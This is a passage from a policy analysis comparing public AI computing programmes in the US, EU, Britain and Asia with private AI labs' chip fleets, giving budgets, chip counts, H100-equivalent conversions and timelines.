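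According to Nvidia (2026), OpenAI will lease the data centre for 20 years, so the government will not run the computers. The first phase will supply 4.25 gigawatts to the computing equipment, with an option for a further 3.75. If Nvidia filled all 8 gigawatts with GB200s, the campus would hold about 9.6 million H100e, more than five times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise the total.

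Even with federal land and private money, the Ohio campus will take years to build. The first capacity should come online in 2028, about two years after the announcement, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. The Department of Energy expects construction to take four years. The developers had already secured high-voltage equipment, which has one of the longest waits. Local consent also takes time. On 18 November 2026, Pike County was still asking residents to comment on draft terms for up to 17 buildings, including a 15-year property tax exemption in return for payments of up to $1.5 billion (Pike County, 2026).

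Two other federal sites are at an earlier stage. Private companies plan to invest more than $100 billion at Paducah in Kentucky, and the government has chosen a company to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to Nuclear News' *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* (2026). A public project could put its own machines on such land, but it would have to compete with companies ready to pay for everything.

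Faster permits could save more time than cheap land. Between 2010 and 2018, federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average, longer than it takes to build most data centres. Epoch AI thinks reviews would be a smaller obstacle under the present government, and notes that a developer can start applying before funding arrives. New transmission lines are harder to speed up. They typically take about ten years and often meet political opposition, which is a good reason to build power stations next to the data centres.

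### Trial runs before the large one

Training a model hundreds of times larger than the last one takes preparation, however many chips are available, because some faults appear only at a new size. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 55 a day, and a cluster of 17 million would lose about 9,300 a day, or about one every nine seconds. Software that paused the whole run after each failure might be tolerable with 100,000 chips but useless with 17 million.

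Developers therefore do derisking runs at intermediate sizes. Even a moderate step can be difficult. GPT-4.5's final run used roughly 20 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and it took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. Berg and Ho suggest that the time needed for derisking runs may be part of the reason. The project they describe would aim for a run about 400 times the size of Grok 4's.

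Trials need little machine time once a large cluster exists. A cluster that can do 2e29 FLOP in 100 days can do a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in two and a half days, and one a hundred times the size in 25 days. Working out why a trial went wrong, changing the software and trying again is slower, and doubling the number of chips does not halve that work.

A project that bought its chips over three years could do much of this while it waited for later deliveries. A project that pooled existing chips would have them almost at once, so testing could become its main delay. If the government had already committed the money, either project might save time by preparing the next run before it had the results of the last one. Companies tend to expand in steps and wait to see what each model earns before paying for the next.

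### Staff and purchasing rules

Few people have trained frontier models, and most of them work for a handful of companies. Google credited slightly fewer than a thousand people on Gemini Ultra. At the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed, a thousand researchers would cost $330 million a year, which is less than 0.3 per cent of a $122 billion budget. At $10 million each, they would cost 8 per cent of it.

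A government may not be allowed to match the salaries that AI companies pay. According to Epoch AI, Meta made enormous pay offers in 2025 to attract leading researchers, and ordinary civil-service salaries are far lower. Much of the pay at AI companies is also in shares, which a government agency cannot issue. Cottier and colleagues' figures imply that equity made up 40 to 50 per cent of staff costs for the models they studied.

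A government could avoid the pay limits by hiring companies to do the work and leaving the researchers on their payrolls. The USCC's proposal to contract with AI and cloud companies would allow this. The project could also begin without first assembling a research team, though the companies would have to take people off their own models. Construction needs far more workers than research does. The Department of Energy expects the Portsmouth project alone to employ more than 10,000 people over four years to build its data centre, power stations and transmission lines.

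Contracts of this size take time to award because public agencies usually have to invite competing bids, and losing bidders can challenge the result. Congress also usually funds agencies' purchases one year at a time, whereas AI hardware suppliers sell several years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers extend beyond fiscal 2030, and OpenAI's lease in Ohio lasts until the late 2040s. Without the multiyear contracts that the USCC proposed, a public buyer would struggle to match the long-term orders that now reserve the output of the memory factories.

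## What the United States government provides now

The federal government's main programme for AI in research is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it through its 17 national laboratories, which already run some of the world's largest supercomputers. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The programme is meant to apply AI to physics, energy, biology and defence, and it includes no plan to build a general model that would compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

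Most of its work consists of research projects on 33 "National Science and Technology Challenges", which range from fusion power to the design of weapons components. In one project, Idaho National Laboratory and its partners will apply AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants. In another, Brookhaven National Laboratory is working on a model that can simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours.

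The mission is also building a shared computing service, the American Science and Security Platform, to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial clouds, scientific data and instruments. According to Department of Energy slides, two teams share the civilian part of this work. The American Science Cloud team provides catalogues of data and models and a common way to run jobs at different laboratories. The Transformational AI Models Consortium writes software that many projects can reuse for tasks such as preparing data, testing models and running AI agents.

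The president's order did not include a budget for new machines. It told the energy secretary to identify computing resources that the government already had or could use through industry partners, as the supercomputing commentator Glenn Lockwood points out. The mission's new machines come from deals that the energy department had made earlier that autumn, in which companies pay part of the cost and receive a share of the computing time.

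### The announced sums

The amounts in the table should not be added together, because some of them overlap. They also cover different periods.

| Date | Amount | What it covers | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | The platform and related research | Mostly the department's ordinary research budget |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Grants to research teams | Mostly the department's ordinary research budget |
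| July 2026 | over $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 federal agencies | Only partly explained |
| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and credits | Companies and other partners |
| Request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Running three new machines, and quantum computing | Money set aside earlier for hydrogen |
| Senate draft for 2027 | up to $467.8 million | Genesis work in three of the department's offices | New appropriation, not yet law in late November |

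Little of the first $613 million was new money. Most of it came from the department's regular annual funding or from money the laboratories control themselves, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Some came from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of 2025. Lockwood's list of what was in the December package includes $40 million for the science cloud, $30 million for the model consortium and $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme far older than the Genesis Mission.

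The figure of more than $5 billion comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies' contributions include research awards, datasets and the use of facilities, and the announcement did not separate new money from existing budgets. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, gives the largest shares that officials named at the time:

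- over $250 million from the Department of Energy, for the first research awards
- over $200 million from the Department of Defense in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027
- over $100 million from NASA over several years

These add up to about $1.85 billion, a little over a third of the $5 billion total. Most of that is defence money for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but Congress had not agreed the year's defence budget by late November. So only about $450 million can be traced to budgets that Congress had already passed.

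The partners' $2.5 billion is mostly computing time, access to models, and tokens (prepaid use of a company's AI service) rather than cash, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Google's share is $40 million of tokens and cloud credits. A donor can count such gifts at its normal selling price, which may be well above what they cost to provide. If all $2.5 billion were chip time at $2 an hour, it would pay for about 143,000 H100s for a year. OpenAI expected to spend 20 times the partners' total on computing in 2026.

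### What Congress has decided

The one large sum meant for the machines was in the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 (Zhang 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The Department of Energy asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, to operate three AI supercomputers, improve the laboratories' buildings and power supplies, and develop quantum computing. The money would have come from funds that Congress had approved under President Biden for hydrogen projects, so it was not additional spending. The same request would have cut the department's Office of Science, which pays for most of its basic research, by $1.1 billion, or 13 per cent, to $7.14 billion.

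Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request for Genesis, FedScoop reports, although the Senate's version was then only a committee draft. That draft caps Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million, 39 per cent of the request. The House committee's bill also rejects the proposed cut to the Office of Science and gives it 1 per cent more, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026).

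As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a 2027 spending law for the department, and a stopgap law was funding it at 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the responsible House subcommittee, said in October that he expected the bill to pass before that date. If it does not, the mission would probably have to pay for its work out of existing programmes under another stopgap, since stopgap laws generally do not let agencies start new programmes.

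### Whether research money was diverted

Some scientists say the mission has been taking money from other research. Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, reported that programme budgets in nuclear and particle physics would fall by about a third in fiscal 2026, although Congress had kept the Office of Science's total roughly steady. Lockwood thinks the department took the $293 million from its own research offices, renamed it, and is making those offices' researchers compete to get it back.

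Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputed the reports in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he wanted Congress to provide more. He has also complained about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

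The largest claim, from Granted AI's *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, is that the department is moving nearly 10 per cent of an $8.4 billion budget, or about $840 million. The December and March packages total $613 million, or 7 per cent, and part of that went to existing programmes that continued under a new heading. But if the total budget stayed level and most of the money came from inside it, the new grants must have displaced other spending. Researchers whose fields are among the 33 challenges can apply for the money again, but others cannot, and they now have more competitors. Of the 342 institutions in the first 278 projects, 157 were companies and 142 were universities, although taking part does not always mean receiving money.

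The March call for the grants drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and in July the department chose 278 projects, about one for every 18 submissions. The odds were probably somewhat better than that, because the count may include letters of intent, which teams could send for the larger grants by the same deadline.

The call offered two sizes of grant. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to show that AI improves some piece of research. If spent entirely on chips at $2 per H100-hour, $750,000 would buy 375,000 H100-hours, somewhat more than the multi-token prediction experiments used. A Phase II team gets $6 million to $15 million over three years. At the same rate, $15 million would buy 7.5 million H100-hours, about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B's final training run used. The grants also have to cover salaries, but some teams can use the department's machines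 as well.

In October 2026 the Department of Energy awarded another $159 million in Phase II grants and $96 million to early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). That brought the Genesis Mission to 297 projects at 369 institutions.

### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

Three new machines carry the Genesis name. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, opened to scientists in November 2026. Equinox and Solstice will both be at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

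The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, lists more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips and a peak speed of 20 exaflops in 8-bit numbers. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit peak gives:

2.0e19 ÷ 1.979e15 ≈ 10,100 H100e

TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) calculates that Lux has about 4,030 chips, based on a 64-bit peak of 317 petaflops for the machine and 78.6 teraflops for each chip. Each chip is therefore equal to about 2.5 H100e. Lockwood's figure of 10,000 chips is much too high.

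Lux entered the TOP500 list at number 14, with about a sixth of the speed of Frontier, Oak Ridge's older supercomputer. The list ranks computers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Lux's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is 40 exaflops, 126 times its 64-bit peak.

The other two machines come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), which gives Equinox 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. At 2.53 H100e for each chip, the rate for the GB200, the three machines compare as follows:

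| Machine | Chips | Capacity | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | about 4,030 AMD MI355X | 10,100 H100e | Open |
| Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,300 H100e | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell, as announced | 253,000 H100e | Planned |
| Total | | 288,000 H100e | |

The department planned to have Equinox in 2026, but its 24 November account of the mission's first year lists only one new supercomputer as deployed.

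Solstice may turn out much more powerful than the table shows. Argonne National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission* also says it will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. But according to *US Energy Secretary and NVIDIA Unveil Plan to Supercharge AI*, an unsigned article about a public event, the chips will be Vera Rubins, the generation after Blackwell. The article quotes an Nvidia executive, Ian Buck, as saying the machine will reach 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per chip. A Blackwell GB200 reaches only about 5 petaflops in 8-bit numbers and 10 in 4-bit, so Buck's figure cannot describe Blackwell chips. It matches the speed that Nvidia advertises for Rubin when it runs finished models in 4-bit numbers.

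The department's release is the better source for what it announced in 2025, but the plan has probably changed since. Nvidia gives a lower speed for training on Rubin, 35 petaflops in 4-bit numbers. Halving that for 8-bit gives 17.5 petaflops, or about 8.8 H100e per chip, so a Rubin version of Solstice would have roughly 880,000 H100e. Buck also called Solstice five times larger than all the TOP500 machines combined. That comparison is fair only if he also converted the other machines' speeds to 4-bit.

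### How the machines compare with one company

OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Lux has 0.6 per cent of that. All three machines together would have about 17 per cent if Solstice uses Blackwell chips, or a little over half if it uses Rubin. Both shares will be lower by the time Solstice opens, because OpenAI's fleet is growing quickly.

Solstice would be a large cluster even by AI companies' standards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips of the Blackwell family, and the announced version of Solstice would have the same number. At 40 per cent utilisation, Solstice could do about 1.7e27 FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the compute used to train Grok 4. Equinox could do 1.7e26 under the same conditions, about four and a half times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The department has said that scientists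 will use the two machines to train "frontier models" for open science. Solstice would be big enough for that if the laboratory used it for one job for months, but the mission's other projects would then have much less computing power.

Buying Solstice outright would cost about $8 billion, nearly seven times the mission's request that Congress turned down. This assumes 253,000 H100e at the 2026 price of about $32,000 each, including the building. Equinox and Solstice would together draw about 230 megawatts with Blackwell chips, so at $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt they would cost a little over $200 million a year to operate. If the government paid all of it, that alone would take up nearly half of the Senate's proposed ceiling.

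### Who gets time

The department can afford machines like these because it shares them. AMD supplied part of the money for Lux, the first of two machines in its $1 billion deal with the department (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

In return, AMD will be able to use about half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year, the laboratory said in The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). A node is one server with eight chips. The other half goes to Genesis projects, including fusion plant design, AI models for new materials, and river-flow forecasts for power stations in the Tennessee Valley.

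The Genesis half comes to about 35 million H100e-hours a year:

1.75 million node-hours × 8 chips × 2.5 H100e ≈ 35 million

This is slightly more computing power than Llama 3.1 405B's final training run used. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply the same amount in about 20 hours.

Most academics cannot afford the half that is for sale, since few have any money for cloud computing. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility requires a partner to commit to at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, equivalent to running 40 nodes continuously. At $2 per H100e-hour, that much time would be worth about $7 million.

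Equinox and Solstice will follow the same approach, which the department calls shared investment and shared computing power. When it announced the two machines, the department did not specify how their time would be divided, so the 278,000 H100e they would add is an upper limit on what public researchers could use. Under the terms that apply to Lux, public researchers would get about half.

### The National AI Research Resource

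The Genesis Mission serves scientists working on problems the government has chosen. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a separate and much smaller programme run by the National Science Foundation, gives academics and teachers access to computing for work on AI itself. Its users can study how models work or how to make them safer, which few Genesis projects do.

The original plan for the National AI Research Resource came from a task force that Congress had set up. In January 2023 the task force proposed that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion on computing and other resources in three purchases of $750 million, two years apart. At 2026 prices, each purchase would buy about 23,000 H100e. All three together would buy about 70,000, or 4 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The task force wanted at least one machine large enough to train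 a model with a trillion parameters.

Congress did not provide that money. In January 2024 the foundation instead started a two-year pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. The pilot offered time on supercomputers that the government already paid for, and donations from companies. Nvidia promised $24 million of computing and $6 million of software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. At $2 per chip-hour, the $44 million of computing would pay for 22 million H100-hours, or about 1,250 H100s running for two years. At cloud companies' higher list prices, it would pay for fewer.

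The first round, in May 2024, gave computing time to 35 projects, and several hundred teams had joined by mid-2025. If 400 teams shared the donated computing equally, each would get about 55,000 H100-hours, worth $110,000. That would be enough to train Pythia-6.9B several times and is more than most academic groups can get from their own university, but it is less than DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study used.

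The pilot's two years were due to end in January 2026. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" version to follow it, and the foundation then invited bids to run an operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. The money is for staff and software to run the service, so the computing still has to come from donors and from machines that other programmes pay for. If the full $7 million a year were spent on chips instead, it would rent about 400 H100s.

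## Public computing programmes in Europe, Britain and Asia

The European Union's plans for public computing are far larger than the American research resource. In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed five "AI gigafactories" for training and running frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100e. A €20 billion fund would pay about a third of each site's capital cost. The gigafactories would add to 19 smaller "AI factories", with up to 25,000 H100e each, for researchers and small firms.

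By late November 2026 the plan had changed to seven sites, four of them smaller than first proposed. Planned public support had halved to €10 billion, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, and the Commission hoped for another €20 billion from private investors. Construction had not begun, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

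### What the European Union is offering

EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, invited bids on 30 July 2026. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into two sizes and the building work into two phases:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity, first phase | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
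| Minimum capacity, second phase | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Minimum power for computing equipment, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. Only the first phase has a firm budget, €1 billion from the EU. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, which governments have yet to agree on.

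At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 220,000 H100e in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. They would need 930 megawatts in all. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 1.5 million H100e and draws more power. The strongest European machine today, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100e by EuroHPC JU's estimate.

The winning companies must finance and run the sites, with no public money for construction. The EU and member states will buy computing time from them for five years. The EU's purchases at each site cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the site's computing equipment.

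That ceiling may matter more than the sums in the table. A large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. The equipment for 100,000 H100e would cost about €2.3 billion, based on the 2026 price of $32,000 each minus the fifth that pays for buildings and other items. (The exchange rate comes from DW's report on the launch, which put €30 billion at $34 billion.) The EU could contribute no more than €400 million to a site of that size. A consortium would need about 260,000 H100e to receive the full amount, and more if chips keep getting cheaper.

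The public share of the computing time is also modest. In the first phase, the EU and member states will spend at least €2 billion (about $2.3 billion) if every site claims its full amount. At $2 per H100e-hour, this would pay for about 26,000 H100e running continuously for five years, roughly the capacity of JUPITER. The number will probably be lower, because this spending also covers software and support. Sites must offer public users a single large block of chips for a big training run, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

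### Bidders, sites and dates

The Commission originally planned to choose sites by the end of 2025. It then set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids, which EuroHPC JU moved to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived, although bidders for contracts of this size rarely submit weeks early. On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November it moved the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December.

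Governments have been slow to commit money. Eighteen of the 27 member states have promised about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which cites Politico. That would cover the €1 billion needed for the first phase but not the €5 billion needed for both phases. The Dutch government said in March that its budget had no room for the commitment.

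The known bidders include large companies. Spain's consortium consists of the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain. In the Czech Republic, the broadcasting company České Radiokomunikace wants to turn a data centre near Prague into a gigafactory. It has already started building and will open the centre even if its bid fails, so public money there might add little capacity.

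A site must be running within 18 months of the contract, which rules out most places without permits and a power connection. In Poland a data centre takes about 49 months on average, including about 25 spent waiting for decisions, appeals and agreements from some 20 public bodies, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI*. Portugal's government tried to remove one of these obstacles on 26 November by guaranteeing its bid a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports. That is comfortably enough for a large site's 150 megawatts, even with cooling.

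The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027, so the first chips would be running by late 2028. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November only that she hoped projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). If consortia don't sign contracts until the end of 2027, the machines might not run until mid-2029.

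By mid-2029, a gigafactory of the minimum size, 100,000 H100 equivalents, could not train a frontier model. It could do about 6.8e26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Grok 4's training took in 2025. Even if growth in training compute slows to 3.6-fold a year, the largest private run in mid-2029 would use more than 100 times as much.

### Would anyone use them?

In *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief from the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker (2025) argues that the Commission is wrong to blame Europe's shortage of frontier models mainly on a lack of computing power. Sieker points out that Europe also lacks researchers and that its laws make it harder to train on text collected from the web. In 2022, 57 per cent of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States, and 16 per cent in Britain, France and Germany combined.

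Sieker also argues that Europe has too few frontier developers to fill seven gigafactories. A cluster of 100,000 H100e normally depends on one or two such developers that rent most of it. Of the 36 known models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP by October 2025, American companies trained 28, Chinese companies six and the French company Mistral two. Mistral was the only European developer among them. Sieker therefore recommends that the gigafactories serve many smaller users, such as start-ups, manufacturers and universities. These users don't need frontier clusters and can already rent chips from private cloud companies. To compete, a gigafactory would have to offer training, ready-made software and support, and its bidders should show how much computing their customers have promised to use.

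The European Commission argues that a public customer can get the market started. Private investors hesitate because energy costs more in Europe and permits take longer. If governments commit to buying computing time for years, a site has some guaranteed income before it finds other customers. The Commission also cites its early call for interest, which drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, when Virkkunen had expected four or five. Their backers suggested investing more than €230 billion, Agence Europe reported. But the proposals came mostly from companies that wanted to build data centres, so they are weak evidence of how many customers would rent the chips.

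EuroHPC JU has adopted some of what Sieker recommended. Bidders must show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent from customers, and the public buyers will pay for managed services instead of bare chips. At medium sites, half of the computing time they buy will go on platforms for developing models and half on finished AI services. At large sites the split is 60 to 40. These splits cover only the time that governments buy, and a developer can also run finished models on a development platform. The industry experts in Fakti's report object to the equal split because 70 per cent of demand is for inference, but they treat it as a rule about training and inference for the whole site.

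Industry experts told the outlet Reporter, as relayed by Fakti, that their main concern was demand, because very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The sites could still find customers, because frontier developers want more chips than they can get and EuroHPC JU allows large foreign cloud companies to act as main customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that this could defeat the programme's purpose of making Europe less dependent on those companies. They would control the services they ran on European sites, and some of the EU's sovereignty rules would not apply to those services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google may account for about 65 per cent of European demand for data centres by 2028, according to the Commission's assessment.

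### A "CERN for AI"

A different proposal would have Europe train frontier models itself. In *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues recommend a single publicly funded institution modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already cited CERN as a model for a planned European AI research council. The institution proposed in the report would have one main base for its researchers and one to five separate computing sites.

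The proposal includes €30 billion to €35 billion for computing over three years, which it describes as enough to be competitive. That is about the same as the gigafactory programme, but one institution would control all the chips and use them for its own research.

The case for spending so much comes from comparing Europe with American companies. In 2024 the EU's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The ratio is 56 to 1, but the report puts the gap at roughly 100 to 1 because most of the European chips were older. Its inventory supports this estimate, since the European chips come to about 14,000 H100e when converted by their 16-bit speeds. The report also lists the largest clusters of the time, including xAI's 100,000 chips and a planned cluster of 200,000 next-generation Nvidia chips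 for OpenAI.

The same comparison can be repeated with newer prices and fleets:

| | Price per H100e | What €30–35 billion buys | Compared with OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 price, end-2024 fleet | $56,000 | 610,000–710,000 H100e | 1.6–1.8 times |
| 2026 price, end-2025 fleet | $32,000 | 1.06–1.24 million H100e | 0.6–0.7 times |

In 2024 the proposed budget would have bought more computing power than any single developer had. It would now buy less than Colossus 2 alone has. The same money buys 1.75 times as many H100e as in 2024, but OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025. Buying as much computing power as OpenAI could rent on average in 2026, between 2.9 and 3.8 million H100e, would cost €82 billion to €107 billion, about three times the proposed budget.

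If the institution had all 1.1 million H100e at once and used them for a single run, it could do about 7.5e27 FLOP in 100 days, 15 times Grok 4's training compute. If the largest private run grows fivefold a year, it would reach that size in the spring of 2027. The institution would not have all its chips by then, because its money would be spread over three years.

The report aims for trustworthy AI, which it treats as an unsolved scientific problem. It proposes that the institution pursue several approaches at once because nobody knows which will work. This is a strong argument for a research institution, but splitting the chips among approaches makes it harder to compete on size. Five equal programmes would each have a little over 200,000 H100e, about a third of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025. An even division would waste much of the money, since many approaches can start small, as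 the transformer did. But testing any one approach at the frontier would take nearly all the institution's chips.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has a public computing service for AI research, the AI Research Resource, whose first capacity came from two machines. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an H100-generation chip. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips and began operating in early 2024.

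The government calls Isambard-AI a 21-exaflop machine. That figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chips can skip many multiplications by zero, which doubles the advertised speed. Without this feature, which the H100e measure leaves out, Isambard-AI has a speed of about 10.8 exaflops and counts as 5,448 H100e. Dawn's chips each reach 832 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, compared with 989 for the H100, so the whole machine has about 860 H100e. Together the two machines have about 6,300 H100e, or 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

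Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about $55,000 per H100e, almost the same as the mid-2025 price used in the table above. If it ran only one training job for 100 days, it could do about 3.7e25 FLOP, as much as Llama 3.1 405B's final training run.

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Less than a year later it promised £1 billion to increase the resource's capacity 20-fold by 2030. Its Compute Roadmap of July 2025 gives the target as 420 exaflops, again counting the skipped zeros, or about 106,000 H100e.

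At the 2026 price, £1 billion would buy only about 42,000 H100e. To meet the target with that money, the government would have to pay about $13,500 per H100e. If prices fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, they will reach that level in about 2029 or 2030. The government could therefore meet its target by buying most of the chips late, but researchers would have much less computing power until then.

The state research funder, UK Research and Innovation, allocates much of the computing time through competitions. Its entry-level route offers up to about 10,000 chip-hours over three months, worth about $20,000 at $2 an hour. That is enough to fine-tune a large model but only about a seventh of what DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study needed. Larger awards go mainly to projects that match government priorities. An official plan of January 2025 recommended letting programme directors assign large blocks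 of time to ambitious projects, and the government has promised the AI Security Institute priority access. Running all year, the two machines would supply about 55 million H100e-hours, so a few projects the size of Llama's final run would use all of it.

### India, Japan, South Korea and China

The table gives the main public programmes in four Asian countries. The figures come from government announcements between 2024 and late 2025 and do not include later purchases.

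| Country | Programme and purpose | Public money | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission: subsidised chip time for start-ups, researchers and Indian-language models | ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years from 2024, about 44% of it for computing | About 38,000 of several makes, late 2025 | Roughly 38,000, if the average chip equals an H100 |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0: a shared machine for researchers and companies | Separately, up to ¥72.5 billion ($470 million) in 2024 to help five companies build AI clouds | 6,128 Nvidia H200s in ABCI 3.0, January 2025 | 6,100, without the private clouds |
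| South Korea | Chips for universities, start-ups and teams building national models | ₩1.46 trillion ($1.05 billion) in 2025 | 10,080 Nvidia B200s and 3,056 H200s, ordered in 2025 | About 28,600 |
| China | National network of computing hubs | ¥43.5 billion ($6 billion) of direct state investment by mid-2024 | Not published | No reliable figure for state-owned chips |

Private data centres supply most of these chips, and India's government pays part of the bill, which brings the price for approved users to about 75 cents an hour. The government can also direct many chips to one project, as when it gave Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for six months to train an Indian model. That is about 18 million chip-hours, or 58 per cent of the total for Llama 3.1 405B's final training run, and far more than most public programmes give to one team.

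South Korea's order cost about $37,000 per H100e, somewhat more than the 2026 price including a building. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, but only about 50,000 were for the government. If those were all Blackwell chips, they would equal about 126,000 H100e. Most of the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Counting the whole agreement as a public programme would overstate the government's computing power about fivefold.

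Japan has little public computing capacity, but it may soon subsidise much more. The Japanese press reported in December 2025 that the industry ministry planned to spend about ¥1 trillion, or $6.5 billion, over five years on a new company that would develop Japanese models. If all of it went on computing at 2026 prices, it would buy about 200,000 H100e.

China's public computing is the hardest to assess, because national and local governments, state-owned telecoms companies and private firms all build computing centres. Officials reported that China had 788 exaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity in mid-2025, a category that they normally measure in 16-bit numbers. That equals about 800,000 H100s, less than half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year, but it includes private capacity and old chips. Bank of America analysts forecast in June 2025 that the Chinese government could spend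 up to ¥400 billion (about $56 billion) on AI that year, a figure that covers more than chips.

Much of the Chinese capacity may also be idle. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused. Local governments had built many of the centres quickly, some far from likely customers or with chips poorly suited to customers' work. The reports are hard to check, but they describe the same risk Sieker sees in Europe.

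## How a public programme could divide its computing power

Most existing public programmes share their computers among many users, while a national project like the one the USCC proposed would devote nearly all its computing power to one system. This choice determines which research questions a programme can answer with its budget. A $10 billion machine is a useful size for comparing the options, because it would have about seven times the capacity of JUPITER, Europe's strongest AI machine, and about a tenth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

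### One year of a $10 billion machine

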